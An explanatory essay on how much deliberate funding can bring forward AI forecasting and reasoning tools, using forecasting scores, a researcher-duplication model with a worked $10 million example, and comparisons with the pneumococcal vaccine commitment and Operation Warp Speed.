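# How far deliberate effort can bring forward AI forecasting and reasoning tools

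## What it means to bring a capability forward

AI forecasting and reasoning tools are programs, most of which run on large language models, that help people judge what is true and what is likely to happen. Some estimate the probabilities of future events. Others check the facts in a document or look for weak steps in an argument. Businesses will pay for good predictions and analysis, so developers are likely to build many of these tools even if no one makes a special effort. The main effect of a special effort by a funder or laboratory is that a tool arrives sooner, for example in March instead of September. Estimates of the time gained range from a few days to several years, partly because people use the same name for different measurements.

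Differential technological development is the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that people will probably get around a ban on a technology with large commercial potential, but that we can influence how fast various technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. His examples were developing vaccines before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanobots before the nanobots. Bostrom also wanted to slow the dangerous technologies, but we consider only the speeding up here. The research organisation Forethought has applied the idea to AI applications, and its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) puts the possible speed-up at anywhere from weeks to years.

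### Two tools

An AI system's epistemic capability is its ability to help people find out what is true, for example by forecasting, weighing evidence or analysing an argument. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) contrasts this kind of understanding (forecasting, policy development and philosophy) with building (coding, biological research and robotics). The line is blurry, but it matters because nobody could bring forecasting forward on its own if every gain in it came with an equal gain in everything else. Forethought thinks the two can advance separately because different methods help with each. Builders usually get quick feedback (the code runs or it doesn't), while someone judging a policy has to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias.

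One such tool is the investment firm Bridgewater's forecasting system, which Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe in *AIA Forecaster*. It estimates probabilities for yes-or-no questions, such as whether observers will blame an AI cyberattack for a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster by a certain date. Several AI agents research the question separately, each choosing its next search after reading the results of the last, and each produces a probability with its reasons. A supervisor agent then reviews all the reasoning, identifies disagreements and runs more searches to settle them. Just asking a model to weigh up the forecasts and name a figure did worse than taking the plain average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. Finally, a statistical correction moves the probability away from 50 per cent, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to it.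 They may give 60 per cent to an event that deserves 85.

The core of an AI forecasting or reasoning tool is a general model, a widely usable AI model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, that its developer did not build for one task. The rest of the tool is the harness, software that guides the model's research, runs the model several times and combines the answers. Many sources call the harness a scaffold.

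Assistants that check arguments are rougher so far. *Announcing RoastMyPost* (Gooen, 2025) presented a free web application that splits a blog post into chunks and runs separate checks on them. One check looks up factual claims, another flags possible fallacies, a third redoes the arithmetic, and a fourth picks out the author's predictions and compares them with a fresh forecast. Gooen warned of a significant rate of false alarms. An early user, Aidan Kankyoku, found that the application flagged an opening sentence as unsupported, although most of the post went on to support it. The fact check also wrongly reported that farmed chickens outnumber farmed shrimp. Kankyoku suspected that the underlying models were more of a limit than the application's design.

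### A difference between two dates

Suppose a foundation pays a team to improve a checker of this kind, and a good version appears in June 2027. To work out what its money did, the foundation needs both that date and the counterfactual arrival, the date on which the capability would have reached the same level without the effort. The advance is how much earlier the actual arrival is than the counterfactual one. If the counterfactual arrival is October 2027, the advance is four months.

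Evaluators have to infer when a capability would have arrived without deliberate effort, because nobody can observe it. They can infer the date from the trend in general models, what rivals were working on, or insiders' recollections, but two careful evaluators' estimates can easily differ by a year.

Both dates also depend on what counts as arriving, even for a goal that sounds as definite as "AI that forecasts as well as the best humans." The best humans here are usually superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The usual test is ForecastBench, which, according to Epoch AI, asks models about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing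 ever-improving AI systems with a human baseline from a single exercise in 2024. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of bots finished statistically level with a team of professionals in spring 2026, yet nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Depending on the test, AI either caught up in 2026 or has not caught up yet, so choosing the test after seeing the results can determine whether there appears to be an advance.

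The choice of user can do the same. Kankyoku did not find RoastMyPost's feedback good enough to be very useful. David Reinstein, commenting in the same week, had already found it helpful for blog posts and for evaluating research. If a checker has "arrived" once a working writer finds it worth running, RoastMyPost had arrived for Reinstein by December 2025 but not for Kankyoku.

### When models can support it, when someone builds it, when people use it

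Even with the level, the measure and the user settled, a tool has three dates: when general models become good enough to support it, when someone builds it, and when the people who matter use it. The corresponding bottlenecks in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026) are the quality of the underlying models, development effort, and adoption and trust. In Forethought's view, the models had been the main obstacle two years earlier, but by 2026 they were good enough for a number of useful tools that nobody had yet built.

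A small team can do little to change when general models become good enough, because the large laboratories mostly determine that. But the team can shorten the wait between that date and a working tool. For a tool that nobody else cares about, the wait may be long, and there may be a lot to gain by shortening it.

Building a tool earlier does not always mean that people use it earlier. Suppose a ministry reviews its software once a year, in January. If a forecasting tool is ready in August instead of November, the ministry's analysts still get it the same January. If it is ready in December instead of February, they get it a year earlier. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes people typing in a question about the future, as they would a web search, and getting back a probability as good as a superforecaster's. General models could make this possible long before any company offers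 it, and a company could offer it for years before a cabinet office relied on it.

### How forecasters keep score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes over all the questions, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 per cent to every question gets 0.25.

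Differences that matter to forecasters look tiny on this scale. On 498 past ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues report scores of 0.1221 for OpenAI's o3 model alone, 0.1110 for superforecasters and 0.1076 for the AIA Forecaster; the last two are too close to tell apart. In a separate comparison that left out the supervisor and the final correction, letting the model direct its own searches improved the score from 0.1230 to 0.1140.

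Metaculus's peer score measures how much better or worse a forecaster did than others on the same question, and higher is better. According to Metaculus's *Scores FAQ*, it is calculated by taking the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, subtracting the average of the same figure for everyone else, and multiplying by 100. If one person gave the true outcome 80 per cent and two others gave it 60 and 50, their peer scores are about +38, −5 and −33. The scores on any question sum to zero. Because a peer score depends on who else is forecasting, a forecaster's score falls when stronger forecasters join, even if their own forecasts are as good as before.

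### From points to months

A lead is how far a specialised system is ahead of the best general model at one moment. It can be in points of score, but points mean little to anyone outside the field, so it helps to turn them into time:

months gained = score gained ÷ score that general models gain per month

Suppose a harness adds 6 points to a general model's score, and general models gain 1 point a month. The harness brings that score forward by 6 months, because general models will need that long to reach it without the harness. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) uses the same calculation and estimates that a good harness is equivalent to about nine months of general progress.

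The same calculation works for a gap as well as a lead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from October 2025, gave Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and estimated that models were improving by 0.016 a year. At that rate, the gap of 0.020 would take fifteen months to close. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028, a range of more than two years and so longer than the gap itself.

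Much of the difficulty in estimating the lead comes from the denominator, the rate at which general models improve. If they really gain somewhere between half a point and 2 points a month in the invented case, the lead is somewhere between 12 months and 3. The numerator and denominator also have to come from the same scale and, for peer scores, the same crowd. For instance, the AIA Forecaster beat o3 by 0.0145, which would be a lead of about eleven months at the institute's rate. But the institute adjusts its scores for question difficulty, and Alur and colleagues report plain Brier scores, so the eleven months is a rough guess at best.

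The rate at which general models improve can also change. In a fast takeoff, AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of normal progress happen in months. General models might then gain 10 points a month, and the 6-point harness would bring the capability forward by eighteen days.

How long the lead lasts is another matter again. Persistence is the time before general progress or other developers erase a lead, and it depends heavily on what happens to the harness after its first release. Here is the invented case again, starting from a general model that scores 20:

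| Months after release | General model alone | Harness left on the original model | Harness moved to each new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 26 | 26 |
| 3 | 23 | 26 | 29 |
| 6 | 26 | 26 | 32 |
| 24 | 44 | 26 | 50 |

The lead is gone in six months if the developers leave the harness on the original model. If they keep moving it to new models and it keeps adding 6 points, the lead is still six months after two years. The lead can also end with the next model release, because much of what a harness does is make a model search repeatedly and check its own work, and a laboratory can train its next general model to do that without help. If such a model comes out in month two and scores 26 alone, and the harness adds nothing to it, the lead has lasted two months.

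These figures are leads over general models, not yet advances. An advance is how much earlier a capability arrives than it would have without the effort, given that other developers are also working on it. If one of them would have finished an equally good harness two months later, a six-month lead gave an advance of only two months. For a fixed level of performance, the advance can be no longer than the lead, provided that the forecast of general progress is right.

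Crowding out, where new funding replaces money that others would have spent on the same work, can lower the figure further. Suppose a foundation gives a start-up $1 million to build a forecasting tool, and investors who would have put $700,000 into the same work now spend it on something unrelated. The foundation has added only $300,000 of effort, and an evaluator who credits it with the full million will overstate the advance. A grant for a forecaster that hedge funds already want is more likely to crowd out other funding than a grant for an assistant that checks philosophical arguments.

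## A worked estimate: what ten extra researchers and $10 million buy

A small model from the economics of research can give a funder a rough estimate of how many days sooner a grant would deliver a tool. Suppose 100 researchers are working on an AI forecasting tool and will finish it in two years. The funder pays for ten more at $500,000 a year each, so the grant comes to $10 million. These round numbers are only for illustration and are not estimates of the real field.

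### From researchers to days

In this model, progress piles up until there is enough of it for the tool to work. Let S be the amount needed, T the arrival date without the grant, and L(t) the number of researchers at time t. The field's yearly progress is then

progress per year = L(t)^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number increases progress by only 41 per cent, because some researchers repeat what others are already trying.

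Take λ = 0.5. The 100 researchers make 10 units of progress a year (the square root of 100), so a tool two years away needs S = 20 units. With ten more people, the field makes about 10.5 units a year, and after two years it is about one unit ahead. The original field would have needed a tenth of a year to make that unit, so the advance is about 37 days.

The general formula follows the same steps. Adding ΔL researchers raises yearly progress by roughly λ × L(t)^(λ−1) × ΔL. Summing this up to time T gives the extra progress, and dividing by L(T)^λ, the field's speed when the tool arrives, turns it into time:

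advance ≈ ∫ from 0 to T of λ × (ΔL / L(t)) × (L(t) / L(T))^λ dt

If the field stays the same size, the last bracket equals 1 and the integral is 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 years, which is 0.1 years, or about 37 days. The formula is a first-order approximation, which treats the tenth newcomer as adding as much as the first. Solving the model exactly gives 34 days, which is close enough.

At 37 days for $10 million, each day of advance costs about $270,000. If the field's size stays constant, this price doesn't depend on the length of the grant or the number of people hired, because doubling either one doubles both the cost and the advance. The price equals the field's daily wage bill divided by λ. Here 100 researchers cost $137,000 a day, and dividing by 0.5 gives $274,000.

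### If the field is growing

AI fields rarely stay the same size for two years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that total staff at the laboratories training the most advanced models grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025.

Suppose the forecasting field doubles every year, from 100 researchers to 400, and the tool is still two years away. The ten extra researchers add 10 per cent to the field at the start but only 2.5 per cent by the end. The field is also moving twice as fast by the end, so the same amount of extra progress saves half as much time. Together these two effects cut the advance to about 13 days, and each day gained costs $0.76 million. If the field triples every year, the advance is about 7 days.

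Money spent earlier has more effect when a field is growing. Nearly 8 of the 13 days come from the first year's salaries and just over 5 from the second's, assuming the early work does not go out of date before the tool is finished.

Staff numbers may also understate the growth. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI agents do more and more of the research, ten extra people will become a small share of the effort sooner than one would expect from headcount alone.

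### Estimates of λ

Economists call the duplication that λ represents "stepping on toes", and they do not agree on its size. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) took λ = 1 as their main case, checked their results with 0.75, and said there was no consensus. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses their 0.75 in its projections, so it is not independent evidence for that figure.

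Most studies that try to measure λ find lower values. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled published estimates and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, doubling the researchers raises progress by only 15 per cent. They also found some evidence of publication bias, and higher values in studies that measured research effort by labour, which is what our funder is buying. The earlier estimates in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) range from 0.10 to 0.85. Much of this literature concerns patents or whole economies, which are very different from a team tuning a forecasting program.

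The closest measured case is Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that its developers have updated frequently. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) measured output by the fall in computing needed to reach a given playing strength, and effort by the number of test games developers completed each day. It estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, which would give our funder about 29 days in a constant field. But the estimate is based on tests rather than researchers, and developers may run more tests when they already have a promising idea, so the extra tests would partly be a result of progress. Erdil and colleagues had no way to correct for this.

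Their attempt with productivity in the whole US economy shows why λ is so hard to pin down. They fitted an equation in which progress depends on research effort and on how far the technology has already come:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is research effort, θ is a constant and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology improves. Research effort and US productivity have risen almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, so we can estimate the ratio of λ to β but learn very little about either alone. The 67 years of data contain about as much information on the separate values as three independent observations would. The best fit for λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, and the researchers could not rule out zero, which would mean that extra research effort has no effect.

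The advance depends on λ alone, although the ratio would be enough for many questions about long-run growth. This is because moving all the terms in A to one side of the equation leaves a fixed amount of accumulated I^λ, the threshold S, that the field needs to reach a given level of technology. S is larger when ideas get harder to find, but once we assume that the tool is two years away, β has no further effect on how much sooner the grant makes it arrive.

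A range of 0.2 to 0.75 for λ seems fair. This gives 15 to 55 days in the constant field but only 7 to 16 days in the doubling field, because a higher λ also makes the many later arrivals more productive. The lower half of the range may suit a sudden grant better. Bloom and colleagues point out that duplication and a shortage of talent are likely to cause more trouble when a field tries to expand within a year than when it grows gradually.

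### Researchers also need computers

The model so far includes only people as an input to research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) combines researchers and computing power into one measure of effort. If the two are poor substitutes, new staff who have to share the existing computing power will add little. The paper estimates how well one can substitute for the other, but Cunningham and colleagues judge the result inconclusive.

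Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating an input's marginal contribution from its share of the budget, since the two are roughly equal if a laboratory spends its money sensibly. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. On that figure, 10 per cent more researchers would raise total research effort by about 3.3 per cent, and our estimate would shrink from 37 days to 12. Spending part of the $10 million on computers would not bring it back to 37 days, because the money would then pay for fewer people.

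A team that builds harnesses does not train its own models, so wages may be a much larger part of its costs, and the correction could be small. A funder can ask applicants what share of their costs goes to wages.

### Whose money the grant replaces

The ten researchers count only if they would not have joined the field anyway. Some of the best evidence on this comes from the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which US government agencies give research grants to small firms.

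*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compares firms that officials ranked just above the cut-off for a Department of Energy grant with firms ranked just below it, which should have been about equally promising. The department's 2019 report on the same research covers applications from 1995 to 2013 in energy efficiency, renewable energy and fossil energy. An early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of receiving venture capital and raised its patenting and revenue. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell concludes that these early grants did not, on average, crowd out private capital.

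The programme's larger second-stage grants did much worse, with no measurable effect except a small increase in patents weighted by citations. Almost 40 per cent of first-stage winners never applied for the second stage, and Howell found signs that those who did apply were the weaker firms. According to Howell's slides for the National Academies, a first-stage grant was $150,000 and a second-stage grant was $1 million. If our funder gave its $10 million as a single grant, it would be far above the range in which Howell found good results.

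An older study, Wallsten (2000), concluded that grants from the same programme displaced firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. Its sample was 367 winners and 90 rejected applicants from 1990 to 1992. Firms that already did more research tended to win more grants, and Wallsten used a system of equations to separate that tendency from the effect of the money. Howell's comparison at the cut-off deals with this problem more directly and probably deserves more weight, at least for small grants to energy firms.

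Even so, Howell's result does not show how much research the whole field gains. Venture capitalists who back a grant winner may have less left for its rivals. Other firms may also benefit. Issues in Science and Technology's *Nurturing America's Seed Fund* (2026) reports that the energy department's awards can encourage complementary innovation elsewhere. In our example, if the grant displaces other research funding worth 70 per cent of its value, the field gains three researchers and 11 days. If it instead attracts enough private money for five researchers beyond the original ten, the field gains 55 days.

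Howell found larger effects among firms that were short of money, which fits the worry about funding a forecaster that hedge funds already want.

### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time, starting from the constant field of 100 with λ = 0.5. The cost is based on the funder paying the full $10 million in every case.

| Change to the example | Advance | Cost of a day |
|---|---|---|
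| None | 37 days | $0.27 million |
| λ is 0.2 | 15 days | $0.68 million |
| λ is 0.75 | 55 days | $0.18 million |
| Field doubles every year | 13 days | $0.76 million |
| Field triples every year | 7 days | $1.4 million |
| Field has 20 researchers | 134 days | $0.07 million |
| Field has 1,000 researchers | 4 days | $2.7 million |
| Wages are a third of research costs | 12 days | $0.82 million |
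| Grant displaces 70 per cent of its value | 11 days | $0.91 million |
| Grant displaces all of its value | None | No price buys a day |

(The figure for 20 researchers comes from solving the model exactly, since the approximation would give 182 days.)

In the cases where the grant achieves anything, field size makes the largest difference. It is also the easiest input to get wrong by a factor of ten or more, because it depends on whom the evaluator counts. For a forecasting tool, L could be the few people building forecasting harnesses or the thousands improving the general models underneath. Erdil and colleagues describe the same problem for chess engines, where the relevant effort could be the work on leading engines or all research on game-playing programs. They add that the narrow count often grows much faster in a young field, because it starts small. An evaluator who chooses the narrow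 count to get a small L may therefore also have to accept a high growth rate.

Crowding out is the only input in the table that can bring the advance to zero by itself. The disagreement over λ matters less, since moving λ across its full range changes the answer by a factor of less than four. A funder with a week for research would do better to find out who else is working on the tool, and who would otherwise pay for the team, than to read more papers on λ.

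### The ceiling set by general models

No grant, however large, can gain more time than remains until a general model does the task unaided. Suppose that happens in 18 months. Even a tool finished on the first day would gain at most 18 months. The ten researchers in our example would gain nothing, because they would bring the tool forward only from month 24 to about month 23, nearly five months after the general model arrived.

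The funder will not know in advance when a general model will reach the same capability. If that happens within 18 months, the funding gains nothing, and if it takes longer than two years, the gain is 37 days. If these two outcomes are equally likely, the expected advance is about 18 days.

Recent experience suggests allowing for an early date. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), the best model that the evaluation organisation METR had measured by mid-January 2026 could complete software tasks that take a human expert about five hours roughly half the time. That month the author, who works at METR, made forecasts for all of 2026, and by February thought they were much too conservative about software engineering. A similar error about forecasting tools could remove the whole advance in the example.

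General models matter even if they never do the whole task alone, because the tool improves whenever the model inside it improves. If these improvements contribute as much progress as the 100 researchers do, the total is 20 units a year, and the extra unit from the grant brings progress forward by 18 days. If they contribute three quarters of all progress, the extra unit brings it forward by 9 days. Both figures come from dividing the extra progress by the yearly rate, which is also how a harness's lead is converted into months.

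### Average shares and a 400-hour project

A simpler method leaves out λ and gives each project credit for its share of the work. Our 100 researchers put in 200 researcher-years over the two years. A project of 0.2 researcher-years is a thousandth of that, so it gets credit for a thousandth of the two years, or about 18 hours.

William Kiely used an average of this kind to judge a machine-learning engineer's side project, a tool to automate part of coding. Kiely assumed the project would take 400 hours, about a fifth of a working year, and would speed up AI as much as an average project of that size. Kiely also believed faster progress would raise the risk of human extinction. On those assumptions, people now alive would lose a total of about 17 years of life, or some 370 hours for every hour of work on the project. The total looks large because a tiny change in the date affects all eight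 billion people, who would each lose an average of about a fifteenth of a second.

The extinction risk is separate from the advance. Only the averaging is relevant to our model, and it has two weaknesses.

An average overstates what an extra project adds. If λ is 0.5 and the field is constant, an extra researcher adds only half as much as the average researcher, or 9 hours instead of 18, because others are already trying many of the same ideas. For the ten researchers, the average-share method gives 73 days, while our model gives 37. The two methods agree only if λ is 1, which means no work is duplicated.

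The other came from a commenter on Kiely's estimate, who argued that what matters is advancing the frontier of research, which the large AI laboratories mostly do. A typical project might contribute nothing to the frontier, and might even slow progress by occupying people who would otherwise have worked there. It could also bring more people into AI, some of whom would later work near the frontier. Kiely accepted that if most frontier work happens at the large laboratories, the average project is a poor guide to this one.

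The same objection applies to our 37 days. Suppose the tool's arrival depends on the work of only 20 of the 100 researchers. Ten newcomers would bring it forward by about 134 days if they all joined those 20, and not at all if they joined the other 80. If they were spread across the field in proportion, two would join the 20, which is the same 10 per cent increase as before, so the answer is again 37 days. That figure may be right for a grant that hires people at random, but hardly any real grant would produce it. A funder who can identify the work the tool depends on should expect to do better, but a funder who is mistaken about which work that is may gain nothing.

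### When the model fails

The approximation gives absurd answers when there are very few researchers. If ten people join a field of five, it gives an advance of two years, so the tool would exist on the day they started work. The exact version gives ten months, but that estimate is not much more reliable, because progress in a field of five depends heavily on who the five are and whether one of them is about to leave.

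If nobody is working on the tool, the formula divides by zero. The long speed-ups that Forethought thinks possible are most plausible in neglected areas like this, and much harder to achieve by increasing the effort in a busy field by 10 per cent.

The model also assumes that progress is smooth and that any researcher can contribute to it. Stockfish improved in small steps for years and then jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions. In 2019, an extra programmer making small improvements would have done little to bring that jump forward, while someone who proposed the network might have done a lot.

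Single bottlenecks cause a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues describe two necessary processes whose computing requirements add together. Suppose a forecasting tool uses half its computing to search for evidence and half to weigh it. If researchers cut the computing needed for searching to almost zero, the total falls by about half, but more work on searching then gains almost nothing until someone improves the weighing. Hiring for the search team would then have a λ close to zero, whatever the average for the field.

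Adding researchers won't remove some bottlenecks. A team that wants to test its tool on questions about next year's events has to wait for next year, whether it has ten people or a hundred. Another team may need a record of past forecasts with the forecasters' reasons, and one company may own the only good one. Ten more engineers could spend two years trying to do without that record, while a lawyer who gets the licence signed in March instead of September could save six months for less than the cost of one researcher.

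## Vaccine programmes: the time that large public sums bought

The two vaccine programmes described here are real cases to compare with the hypothetical $10 million grant. In these programmes, governments spent over a billion dollars largely to get vaccines to people sooner, and economists estimated the benefit. We know roughly what each programme cost and when the vaccines arrived, but much less about when they would have arrived without the money.

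### A promise to buy pneumococcal vaccine

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007, when it was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards a vaccine. The pledge was an advance market commitment, in which donors promise to top up the price that manufacturers receive when poor countries buy a product. The donors pay nothing if no country buys it.

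Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) explain in *Advance Market Commitments* that this vaccine was already close to ready. Rich countries had a version for their own strains, and versions for the strains in poor countries were in late-stage trials. The worry was that manufacturers would build too little capacity. A vaccine plant is expensive, and once it is built, buyers can push the price down until the manufacturer cannot recover the cost of building it.

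The donors therefore tied the subsidy to capacity. They expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each committed to supply 30 million a year. This entitled each company to 30/200 of the fund, or $225 million, as an extra payment on early sales. In return, they could charge no more than $3.50 a dose. If the donors had offered only a subsidy per dose, a lone supplier could have built a small plant and still collected the whole fund, though more slowly.

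By 2018 the pneumococcal vaccine was reaching nearly half the children in the 73 eligible countries. To find out whether the advance commitment had sped this up, Kremer and colleagues compared it with rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi, the body that buys vaccines for poor countries, had supported over a similar period without such a commitment. For each year after a vaccine's introduction, they divided coverage in Gavi countries by coverage worldwide. Gavi countries caught up with the world almost five years faster for pneumococcal vaccine than for rotavirus vaccine. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised, and over 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

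The five years are the difference between two vaccines that differed in more than the commitment. Rich countries' earlier experience with pneumococcal vaccine may have helped. Gavi countries can also "catch up" because the rest of the world is slow. Kremer and colleagues had reasons for rejecting the other five vaccine programmes of the period as comparisons (three involved old vaccines, for instance), but that leaves only one comparison. *Unjournal Evals*, an outside review, describes the figures as spreadsheet estimates. All three economists had also helped to design the commitment. They acknowledge that they "lack a valid counterfactual" and do not know when the vaccines would have come without the commitment.

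If we credit the commitment with the full five-year gap, each month gained cost about $25 million. The $1.5 billion seems the right figure to use, since it came on top of the ordinary price and Gavi was buying rotavirus vaccine too. A sceptic who credits the commitment with a tenth of the gap gets six months at $250 million each. Kremer and colleagues think even a small chance of faster adoption would have justified the commitment, because the vaccine cost only $83 per year of healthy life saved.

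More factories could not make governments adopt the vaccine. India, by far the most populous eligible country, waited until 2017 and then began in only five states. Countries had to pay 20 cents a dose themselves. Kremer and colleagues calculate that dropping this charge everywhere would have been worthwhile if it had brought India's limited launch forward by three years.

### Operation Warp Speed

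On 15 May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. Estimates of its cost vary with what they include. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the federal audit office GAO, puts commitments at about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Most accounts put the budget at $18 billion, while two officials involved suggest $26–30 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2022) reports about $29 billion for developing, making and buying vaccines, but that total covers the period to January 2022, long after the programme had wound down.

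Developers usually finish one stage of testing before paying for the next, and they build large plants only after trials show that a vaccine works. This limits their losses if the vaccine fails, but it also delays large-scale vaccination until at least six months after approval, according to *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021).

Warp Speed paid firms to overlap these steps. GAO found that companies combined trial phases or ran them concurrently, did some animal studies during human trials, and began large-scale manufacturing before the results were in. They still gathered early safety data from small groups before starting the large trials. The government also ordered doses of vaccines that no regulator had yet approved, including 100 million from Pfizer for $1.9 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2020). If a vaccine failed, much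 of the money spent manufacturing it would be lost.

The programme backed six vaccines based on three technologies. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues (2024), in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, explain the choice with a model of 20 candidates. The four most promising each had a 28.8 per cent chance of success. If their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 74 per cent. But three of the four used the same technology and could all fail for the same reason, which lowered that chance to 63 per cent. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine, which carries genetic instructions for making a viral protein, raised it to 66 per cent, although the mRNA vaccine had only a 22 per cent chance on its own. λ represents this kind of duplication, where another good candidate adds little if it is too similar to the existing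 ones.

Trying the candidates one at a time would have been cheaper, but even at a year each, finishing four would have taken four years.

Regulators authorised the first vaccine, Pfizer's, on 11 December 2020, less than seven months after the programme began. Vaccines normally take ten years or more to develop, and according to BioCentury, no vaccine for a new pathogen had previously gone from discovery to approval in under four years.

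Supply was less impressive. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's scientific head, had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, but companies had released 63.7 million by 31 January 2021. One manufacturer told GAO that supplies that used to ship within a week were taking four to twelve weeks.

### How much of that would have happened anyway?

The usual ten years is a poor estimate of how long COVID-19 vaccines would have taken without large public funding. Developers normally spend much of that time waiting for money, results or regulators. In 2020 firms had strong reasons to hurry, and the first human trials had started by the end of March, weeks before the US government announced Operation Warp Speed.

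Pfizer produced the first vaccine without US development money, which makes it hard to credit the programme with that vaccine. *How Pfizer's and Moderna's COVID-19 vaccines are tied to Operation Warp Speed* (Valverde, 2020) reports that Pfizer agreed to sell doses once regulators had authorised them, whereas Moderna's agreements also included research funding. Pfizer's order may still have mattered. In Marginal Revolution's *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn't and Can't Do* (2022), the economist Alex Tabarrok recalls earlier outbreaks that ended while vaccines were in development, leaving firms to bear the costs. A guaranteed buyer removed that risk and probably made Pfizer more willing to build capacity early, but Pfizer very likely would have developed a vaccine without the order.

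Moderna was a small company and needed the money more. Without Warp Speed, Americans might have had one vaccine that December instead of two, with fewer doses available but the first injection given on the same date.

Most of the science behind the programme also already existed. D'Souza and colleagues cite a decade of publicly funded work on coronaviruses, on delivering mRNA and on stabilising viral proteins. On a nine-step scale of technology readiness, mRNA vaccines were already at about six or seven. In the Second World War, a US commission likewise built on research from the 1930s to produce a licensed flu vaccine in under two years. Crash programmes against anthrax, which scientists understood less well, failed.

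A forecast from before the programme gives a better baseline than the ten-year norm. In February 2020 Anthony Fauci, who led the US government's infectious disease institute, said a vaccine would be available in 12 to 18 months, according to *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*. That meant between February and August 2021, so the vaccine arrived two to eight months early. Fauci may have assumed generous government help, in which case the programme saved more time than that. Many people at the time thought the forecast too optimistic.

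### The price of a month

Slaoui's own estimate is at the generous end. He claimed that the programme did in six months what normally takes seven years (Michigan Public, 2021). The table's prices for Warp Speed are based on its $18 billion budget, and would be about 60 per cent higher if based on $29 billion.

| Programme | What would have happened otherwise | Months gained | Cost of a month |
|---|---|---|---|
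| Pneumococcal | Coverage rises at the rotavirus pace | about 60 | $25 million |
| Pneumococcal | A tenth of that delay | 6 | $250 million |
| Warp Speed | The work takes seven years instead of six months | 78 | $230 million |
| Warp Speed | Four years from January 2020 | 37 | $490 million |
| Warp Speed | Fauci's later date | 8 | $2.3 billion |
| Warp Speed | Fauci's earlier date | 2 | $9 billion |

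For Warp Speed, the price of the time gained varies by a factor of about 40 depending on the counterfactual. I would put much more weight on the last two rows than on Slaoui's claim, which compares an emergency with ordinary times. If Pfizer would have finished on the same day without Warp Speed, the programme did not bring forward the date of the first vaccine.

Even then, the programme would still have made doses available sooner. If early manufacturing saved the full six months firms usually need after approval, and the programme deserves all the credit, each month saved cost $3 billion. The shortages in January suggest that early manufacturing saved less time, at least for most of the population.

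### What earlier supply was worth

Even $9 billion a month looks cheap next to the damage from the pandemic. The White House's *Operation Warp Speed Delivers Best Early Vaccination Rate of the G20* cites a summer 2020 estimate by its economists that getting vaccines out a month sooner would be worth $155 billion to the United States. The White House was not a neutral judge of its own programme, but at that value, getting vaccines out four days sooner would have covered the $18 billion. D'Souza and colleagues use a much higher figure for the harm to the country, $26 billion a day.

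Castillo and colleagues made the most careful estimate of what extra vaccine supply was worth. They started from an International Monetary Fund forecast that the pandemic would cost the world $12 trillion in output over two years, or $500 billion a month. They doubled the monthly figure to $1 trillion to include damage to health and education, and considered this conservative. They then modelled how fast different amounts of manufacturing capacity would vaccinate the world, and how much harm this would prevent over 24 months. They measured capacity in courses, each being all the doses one person needs, and assumed that half of it would start in January 2021 and the rest in April.

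| Courses per year | Months to vaccinate 70 per cent of the world | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 66.0 | $10.5 trillion |
| 2 billion | 33.7 | $15.0 trillion |
| 3 billion | 23.0 | $17.4 trillion |
| 4 billion | 17.6 | $18.8 trillion |

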